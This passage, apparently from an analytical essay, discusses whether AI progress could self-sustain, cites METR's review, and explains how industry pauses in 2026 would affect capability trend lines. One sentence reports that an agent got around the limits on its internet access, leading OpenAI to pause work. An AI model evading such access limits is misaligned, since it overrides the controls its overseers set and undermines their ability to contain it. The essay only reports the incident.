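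Nobody has measured ε or *r* well enough to settle this. METR saw no shortage of computation, data or ideas that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Tom Cunningham and colleagues have modelled the same feedback, and according to METR's summary of their work, it is still unclear whether it could be strong enough to sustain itself. There is fairly good evidence for some feedback, mostly from one company, but a self-sustaining loop is still a forecast.

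### Pauses and the calendar

The trend could also flatten if developers decide to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September it again paused work on its most capable models, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, and it reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Indian Express lists Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who disagreed.

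Short pauses hardly change the slope. If progress stops completely for two weeks in a year, a rate of 15 ECI points a year falls to 14.4, a drop too small to notice. A three-month stop would lower it to about 11 and stretch the average doubling time from four months to more than five. The slowdown would look much like the early part of a logistic curve, even though no technical limit caused it. Noahpinion gives the example of a threshold that AI would otherwise reach in 2032. Halving the pace would delay it to about 2037.

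If a company delays releasing a model but keeps improving it, public scores level off while the model's ability continues to rise, and the next release then looks like a jump. Companies can also slow progress by moving people to other work, without stopping any training run. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September.

Plotting capability against inputs can distinguish a pause from a ceiling, because a pause only delays the next points on the line, while a ceiling would flatten the line.
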